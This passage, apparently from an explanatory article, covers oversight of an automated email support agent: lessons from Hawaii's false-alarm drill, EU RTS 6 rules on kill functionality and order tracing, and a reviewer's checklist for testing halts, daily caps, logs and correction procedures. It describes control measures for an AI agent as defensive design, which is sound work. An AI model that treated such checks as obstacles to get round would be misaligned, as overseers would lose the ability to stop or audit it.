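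The exercise should continue until staff have sent a correction to every test address that received the error. They can then compare their list with the test inboxes and record how long the correction took.

In Hawaii's drill, the day supervisor thought only the night shift was involved, so nobody was supervising when it began. Oliveira recommended against holding drills during a shift change and wanted drill scripts to leave out phrases used in real emergencies. A surprise exercise should still have one person in charge who knows about it and can end it.

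### A checklist for an outside reviewer

European rules for automated trading are a useful model for reviewing an agent. The EU regulation known as RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018, requires investment firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. Firms must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible. Compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be in constant contact with someone who does.

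Each year the firm must assess its systems and write a validation report. Senior management must approve the report, and the firm's internal auditors, if it has any, must check it. The assessment includes a stress test with twice the highest number of messages the firm handled in the previous six months.

RTS 6 doesn't cover agents that send email, and its kill function can't reverse a completed trade any more than a company can recall a delivered email. But its requirements are specific enough for an outsider to check. A reviewer of the support agent could do the following:

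- Ask an employee who did not build the agent to stop a test run from a phone. Time it until the last message arrives.
- Check that the halt also canceled queued messages and disabled the agent's credentials on every channel.
- Pick ten sent messages at random and have the company identify the agent, version, task and responsible person for each.
- Run the test copy at twice its busiest recent volume, which means 640 emails a day for the support agent. The daily cap should stop it at 400, and the kill switch should still work.
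- Read the latest rehearsal results. They should be less than a year old, postdate the last major change to the agent, and give both the planned and the actual number of messages for each fault.
- Choose one rehearsed fault and have staff rebuild the list of recipients from the logs.
- Ask to see the correction template, the sending capacity set aside for it, and the names of people who can use it without further permission.
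- Find out who outside the agent's team checked the last review, and whether the company fixed the problems it found.
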